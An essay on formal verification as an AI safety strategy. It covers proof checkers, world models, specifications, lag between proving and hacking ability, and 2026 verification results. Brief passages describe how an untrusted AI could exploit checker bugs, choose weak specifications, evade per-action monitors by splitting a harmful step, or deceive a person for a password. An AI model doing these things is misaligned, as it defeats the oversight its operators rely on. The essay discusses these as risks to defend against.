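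Most software lacks the kind of precise, agreed statement that mathematicians have for the Riemann Hypothesis. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything its users will do.

Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it verified libsignal, the encryption library used by the messaging app Signal, with a system called AlphaProof Code. People and Gemini agents drafted the specifications together, and the agents then generated 5.3 million lines of Lean to show that the compiled program behaved as specified. The agents flagged about 1 per cent of the code for human review. According to Tom's Hardware, the team spent most of its effort on specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The proof covers only the library, so code added elsewhere in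 the app could copy messages without contradicting it.

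## What the lag means for safety plans that rely on verification

So far, people have mostly used AI-written proofs about programs to check ordinary software, such as Signal's encryption library. Some AI safety researchers want to go further and accept an AI's work only if it comes with a proof that the work is safe. If AI systems become dangerous before they can supply such proofs, this plan will come too late.

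### An untrusted author and a simple checker

Checking a formal proof takes little computation, whoever wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base a plan for controlling very capable AI on this. They want computer chips that run a program only if it carries a valid proof that it meets its specification, and similar checks in DNA synthesizers, drones and other equipment. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the plan, the terrorists would have to get past proof checks in the design software, the chips, the synthesizer and the drones.

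Most of the programs that pass these checks would be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify easily. AI would discover a method, then rewrite it as code with a proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a small example. An automated process extracted the method a neural network had learned for adding numbers, turned it into Python code, and proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly.

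It may be impossible to write programs for many abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that does the image processing they use to recognize their mother.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of plans. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification describes the effects people will accept. The verifier produces a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

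#### A warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants an AI to write the control program for a delivery robot in a warehouse. The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person. The world model contains three facts: the robot travels at up to 2 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, and people walk at up to 2 metres per second.

The AI writes a program that brakes the robot whenever someone comes within 3.5 metres, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The robot takes one second to stop from full speed and travels 1 metre in that time. A person walking towards it covers at most 2 metres in that second, so they are at least half a metre apart when the robot stops.

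The reasoning in this proof is correct and the verifier accepts it, but the robot could still hit someone because the world model leaves out braking delays and running people. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage, the robot and the person each travel another 0.4 metres, which brings the total to 3.8 metres. If the person runs at 3 metres per second, the total is 4 metres even if the brakes engage instantly.

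The model allows for any human movement up to a maximum speed, without predicting where people will go. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable.

#### How strong a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. For verifiers, the scale runs from 0 (no numerical guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). A strong guarantee needs at least level 8. A machine-checked proof of any length reaches level 9, because people only have to trust the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

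The specification scale runs from 0 to 7. Level 3 covers a few properties that are fairly easy to state formally, such as the warehouse rule, and level 7 would encode everything people might want in every situation. The proofs described so far reach level 9 on the verifier scale, but their specifications fall far below level 7.

### The argument from lag to danger

The worry about the lag is that:

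1. Dangerous abilities, such as hacking, grow with an AI's informal reasoning.
2. The safety plan needs formal proofs.
3. AI systems can produce formal proofs only some time after they can do the equivalent informal reasoning.
4. There will therefore be a period when AI systems are dangerous and the plan can't protect anyone.

#### Hacking and informal reasoning

There is good evidence that hacking ability grows with informal reasoning. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes tests on 21 old bugs in four software projects. The models had to read the source code, work out what rules the program should follow, and find inputs that broke those rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

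Newer models may have memorized some of the bugs, since several could describe them without seeing the code. But of the nine bugs that no model recalled, the same three models still found none, one and five, respectively.

An attacker doesn't need a proof, because running an attack shows whether it works. This check is easy and reliable, so developers could train models to hack by trial and error, much as they train provers with Lean's kernel.

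#### Whether the plan needs formal proofs

The plan by Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't always need formal proofs. It also accepts a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and its level 8 allows testing methods that measure how much of the system's behaviour remains unexamined.

Informal proofs can help too. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 looked for bugs by trying to prove informally that the code was correct. It found eight of the 21 bugs when it had to work out the program's rules itself, and all 21 when researchers told it the rules. But finding no bugs this way doesn't guarantee that there are none, so the plan still needs formal proofs for the strongest guarantees.

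#### Whether formal proofs come later

Formal systems have sometimes been ahead of informal ones. In math contests, they reached silver level about a year before informal systems, reached gold level four days after them, and were the first to prove every problem on a Putnam exam.

The record for long proofs is mixed. OpenAI's model took 17 hours to formalize its Navier–Stokes result, but more than half of the results the company released in October had no Lean proof. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), nobody had systematically tested the Lean code that came with the release to see what it proved.

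Formal ability is weakest in software, where the plan depends on it most. By mid-2026 provers could verify most small programs, but even the best agent on the Vero benchmark failed on more than a third of the multi-file projects.

Where a lag exists, it matters only if it is long compared with the time people need to respond to a new danger. A four-day lag at an olympiad is very weak evidence about whether a lag elsewhere would be long enough.

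### Verification and danger in 2026

The table lists some of the year's milestones. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models, and its "range" is a simulated computer network for the models to attack. "Critical" is the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework.

| Date in 2026 | Verification | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| April | | An AI model completes the UK AI Security Institute's network-attack range |
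| May | Logical Intelligence reports a perfect score for AlephProver on small verified programs | |
| 17 August | Claude agents finish a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | |
| 1 September | | OpenAI designates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity |
| 4 September | Anthropic announces the Fermat proof | |
| 8 October | | Anthropic says it has found more than 29,000 possible security flaws in software |
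| 22 October | Anthropic announces proofs about 123 software libraries | |

The Fermat agents finished 15 days before OpenAI's Critical designation, and Anthropic announced the result three days after the designation. Judging by these dates, advanced verification and dangerous hacking ability emerged at about the same time.

But the Fermat proof doesn't protect any computer. The agents had a one-line goal and a published argument to follow, whereas someone who wants to verify a program often has neither. For hacking, a better comparison is the network attack in April with the library proofs in October, about six months later. Even that comparison makes verification look more advanced than it is, because the library proofs cover only a narrow kind of failure. The exact intervals are also unreliable, since companies choose when to test and announce their models.

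Hackers can also attack software that people wrote years ago, nearly all of which has no formal proof. The dangerous period in the argument had therefore begun by April. AI's limited ability to write proofs only partly explains this, because verifying old software also requires someone to specify what it should do, pay for the work and install the repaired version.

### When one model can do both

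Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped to build a strong prover that was not dangerous. They proposed training an AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it work only with a proof assistant. It would know little about the outside world and would never learn to discuss other subjects with people. People could use it to verify other systems before more dangerous AI arrived.

AlphaProof was fairly close to this idea, because its prover was a small network that wrote only Lean. But many of the best provers of 2026 use general-purpose models. LEAP runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three general Claude models have perfect scores on ProofBench. SiliconANGLE reports that the model behind the Fermat proof was roughly on par with Claude Fable 5.1, one of those three.

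If one general model can both hack and write formal proofs, an improvement in its reasoning can make it better at both at about the same time. This weakens the argument that the lag is dangerous, because formal ability won't trail far behind. But it also removes the head start that a safe, specialized prover would have given defenders. People would have to write specifications, verify important systems and replace old software while dangerous models already existed.

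People may have reason to distrust the AI that writes the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that a proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's intentions. This is a good answer to the worry about false proofs, provided that the checker works. But an AI that can find security flaws can also search for bugs in the checker, like the one behind the false Collatz disproof. If the AI also writes the specification, it can choose one that is easy to satisfy. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want people to stay in charge of specifications, with AI helping them spot omissions.

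Restricting access to a dangerous model also deprives defenders of a good prover. The developer could instead run the model itself and publish only the specifications, proofs and repaired code, which others can check without using the model. Google DeepMind did something similar with Signal. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, the company is publishing its specification and proof for others to use.

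### The case for optimism

Progress since 2023 has been greatest on the steps that the plan's supporters thought hardest. Tegmark and Omohundro divided creating verified software into four steps: discovering a method, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving it correct. They called writing the code and proving it the "two really hard steps". As an example of what people could achieve, they gave the operating system kernel seL4, which they said took "gargantuan effort". In 2026, two researchers working with Claude verified a small kernel in 102 days.

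In 2024 Omohundro also wrote that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. They were right about contest problems and graduate exercises, and AI systems have proved some theorems that specialists had failed to prove.

Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, now helps run a software-verification start-up. He told Metz that "it is possible to do something that was not possible before". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the results for small programs and for the kernel support his claim.

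This progress is also a reason to doubt earlier claims that the proofs themselves would be out of reach. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes the view that proving anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems is probably impossible. Proofs can now cover fairly complicated programs, such as the verified kernel, though a large neural network is far more complicated and nobody designed its inner workings to be easy to analyse.

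### The case that proof was never the bottleneck

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) accepted that AI would probably get better at proving theorems, but argued that the greatest difficulties come earlier, when people have to describe the physical world and define harm. If he is right, a safety plan that relies on verification could fail even if there were no lag.

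One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that part of the lander's computer design had no internal errors, but they didn't prove that the spacecraft would land. He notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. At those rates, eliminating every software failure would reduce a mission's chance of failure only from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

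Biology is even harder, because proving that a machine will never make a harmful virus would require a way to predict what any DNA sequence could do to a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell, with about 2 billion atoms, for 20 minutes of simulated time. The body has around 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a virus can last for years. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says that such a proof would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

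Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a machine is the one the proof describes, since the factory might have made a mistake or someone might have added a hidden circuit. Checking would mean inspecting the physical machine, so the proof alone wouldn't be enough. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and then erases its secret keys, but someone would still have to check that each device was built to its design.

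#### Replies to Dickson

Omohundro replied that people can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't need to verify whatever systems already exist. This is a strong reply for software. The warehouse robot is also easier to verify if its designers limit its speed and keep people out of its lane.

He also argued that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter, and that engineers have reliable models based on them. Another commenter objected that scientists rarely derive useful models from fundamental laws alone. For example, nobody given only quantum theory could work out in detail how water freezes under pressure, and researchers rely on experiments to find good approximations. A complete theory of physics would therefore not provide a usable model of a virus in a human body.

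Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They gave three answers:

- **A world model can include its own uncertainty.** Suppose there is at most a probability ε that the model is wrong at each step. A system with a proof of safety over n steps is then safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is 99.9 per cent. If ε is one in a thousand, it falls to about 37 per cent.
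- **A very dangerous AI would need accurate predictions too.** If an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans in the world, accurate enough models of the world must be possible.
- **Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world.** A world model at least states them openly, so people can examine them.

The formula for uncertainty is useful only if someone knows ε. An attacker would also look for situations where the model is wrong, so a failure rate measured under normal conditions could be much too low.

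The argument about dangerous AI also has a gap. A safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might try, but an attacker needs only one that works and can adjust it along the way. People might also be unable to read the AI's own model of the world.

The answer about assumptions is the most convincing. It shows that testing and training have the same weakness, but it doesn't make a world model easier to build.

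#### Two versions of a safe DNA synthesizer

Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what people would prove. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesizers that provably can't make "certain pathogens" among the easier goals. The machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and the proof would show that it never skips the comparison or makes a forbidden sequence. This wouldn't require simulating the human body.

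This would stop someone from ordering a known virus on the list, but not a new one that an AI had designed to be different. The terrorists in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario have such an AI. Stopping them would require a much harder specification, that the machine never makes anything harmful, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that.

A commenter on Dickson's post drew a similar distinction in software, between proving that a program resists attack and proving that it can't harm other systems. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the proof would have to model the database and every other system the program might contact.

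#### Evidence from 2026

The results of 2026 don't refute Dickson, because most of the progress has been in writing proofs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that AI translations of ordinary language into formal specifications are often well formed but wrong in meaning. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, also think that the difficulty has shifted to specifications and models because proofs have become easier to produce.

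In Anthropic's bug tests, Claude's score for informal proofs rose from eight bugs to 21 when people supplied the rules, which also suggests that working out what the program should do was the harder part for it.

AI may still make specifications easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking it to criticize a specification or find a case where two versions give different results. For the warehouse robot, an AI might ask whether a collision counts if a person walks into the robot just after it stops. This can expose mistakes, but people have to decide which answer they want.

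### What narrow guarantees can do

Verification can provide useful guarantees about particular programs, even if it can't prove that an AI will never cause harm. On 22 October Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a response to AI systems that can now easily find and exploit bugs.

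The team used existing fuzz tests to avoid writing most specifications from scratch. A fuzz test already implies a simple rule, that the program shouldn't crash on any input. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and wrote the proofs, which Rocq checked. When Claude found bugs, it repaired the code and proved the new version correct.

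Testing wasn't enough. One bug in an image decoder took about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory to trigger, so ordinary tests were unlikely to reach it.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only 239 ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but an image decoder could satisfy it and still produce wrong output, such as upside-down photographs.

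Even so, such a guarantee could prevent many attacks. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities to memory-safety errors. It lists three obstacles to verified software: missing tools, high cost and the possibility that nobody will adopt it. AI can help most with the cost, but it can't make companies replace software that already works for them.

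Google DeepMind's work on Signal covered the security properties of the encryption as well as crashes. According to UA.News, it took four weeks, with help from earlier verification by the Signal Foundation. The team also tried the method on older versions with known vulnerabilities, and the proofs failed until the flaws were fixed. This is good evidence that the specification was strict enough to catch real problems. Other teams could test their specifications in the same way.

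Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Verified software would make it harder for an AI to break into a computer, but the AI could still deceive someone into giving it a password. A developer would need other methods to find out whether the AI was likely to try.

### Keeping up with informal output

Even good provers may not be fast or cheap enough to check everything that AI systems produce. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports the size of the library project, which averages about 750,000 lines for each of its 239 entry points. Nobody has to read these lines, but producing them costs money, and a new version of a library may need new proofs. Anthropic expects better models and reused proofs to reduce the cost.

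The backlog of informal results that people have to check is already growing. When Anthropic said on 8 October that it had found more than 29,000 possible security flaws, its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By early November the total was nearly 38,000, and an outside researcher could find only 217 public fixes. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

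Some of this checking doesn't need a formal proof. In Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs, the model had to submit an input that made the old and repaired versions of the code behave differently, and a computer could confirm this by running both. A maintainer could ask for similar evidence with each bug report. Showing that a program has no bugs is much harder, and a proof is most useful for that.

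#### Proving a program once or checking every action

The time needed to write a proof matters less when people can reuse the proof. A company could spend 11 days proving that its robot's control program is safe and then install the program in thousands of robots. But an AI agent that sends messages and runs commands may act every few seconds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took almost six minutes on average to prove a ProofBench theorem, so an agent that needed a new proof of similar difficulty for each action would be too slow for many jobs.

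For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a complicated AI driver with a simpler backup that meets a smaller set of safety rules. While the car is moving, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and the backup takes over if they don't. Engineers can do the slow work of proving the backup safe before the car drives. In the warehouse, a monitor could time the robot's brakes and stop the robot if they take longer to engage than the model allows.

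*Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies this kind of monitoring as the most mature approach in its field, and the only one that companies have demonstrably used in real products. But such monitoring usually guarantees only the next step or few steps. In one study the survey describes, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely. A monitor that checks each action separately could allow an agent to copy a private file into a shared folder that nobody else can open yet, then give everyone access to the folder.
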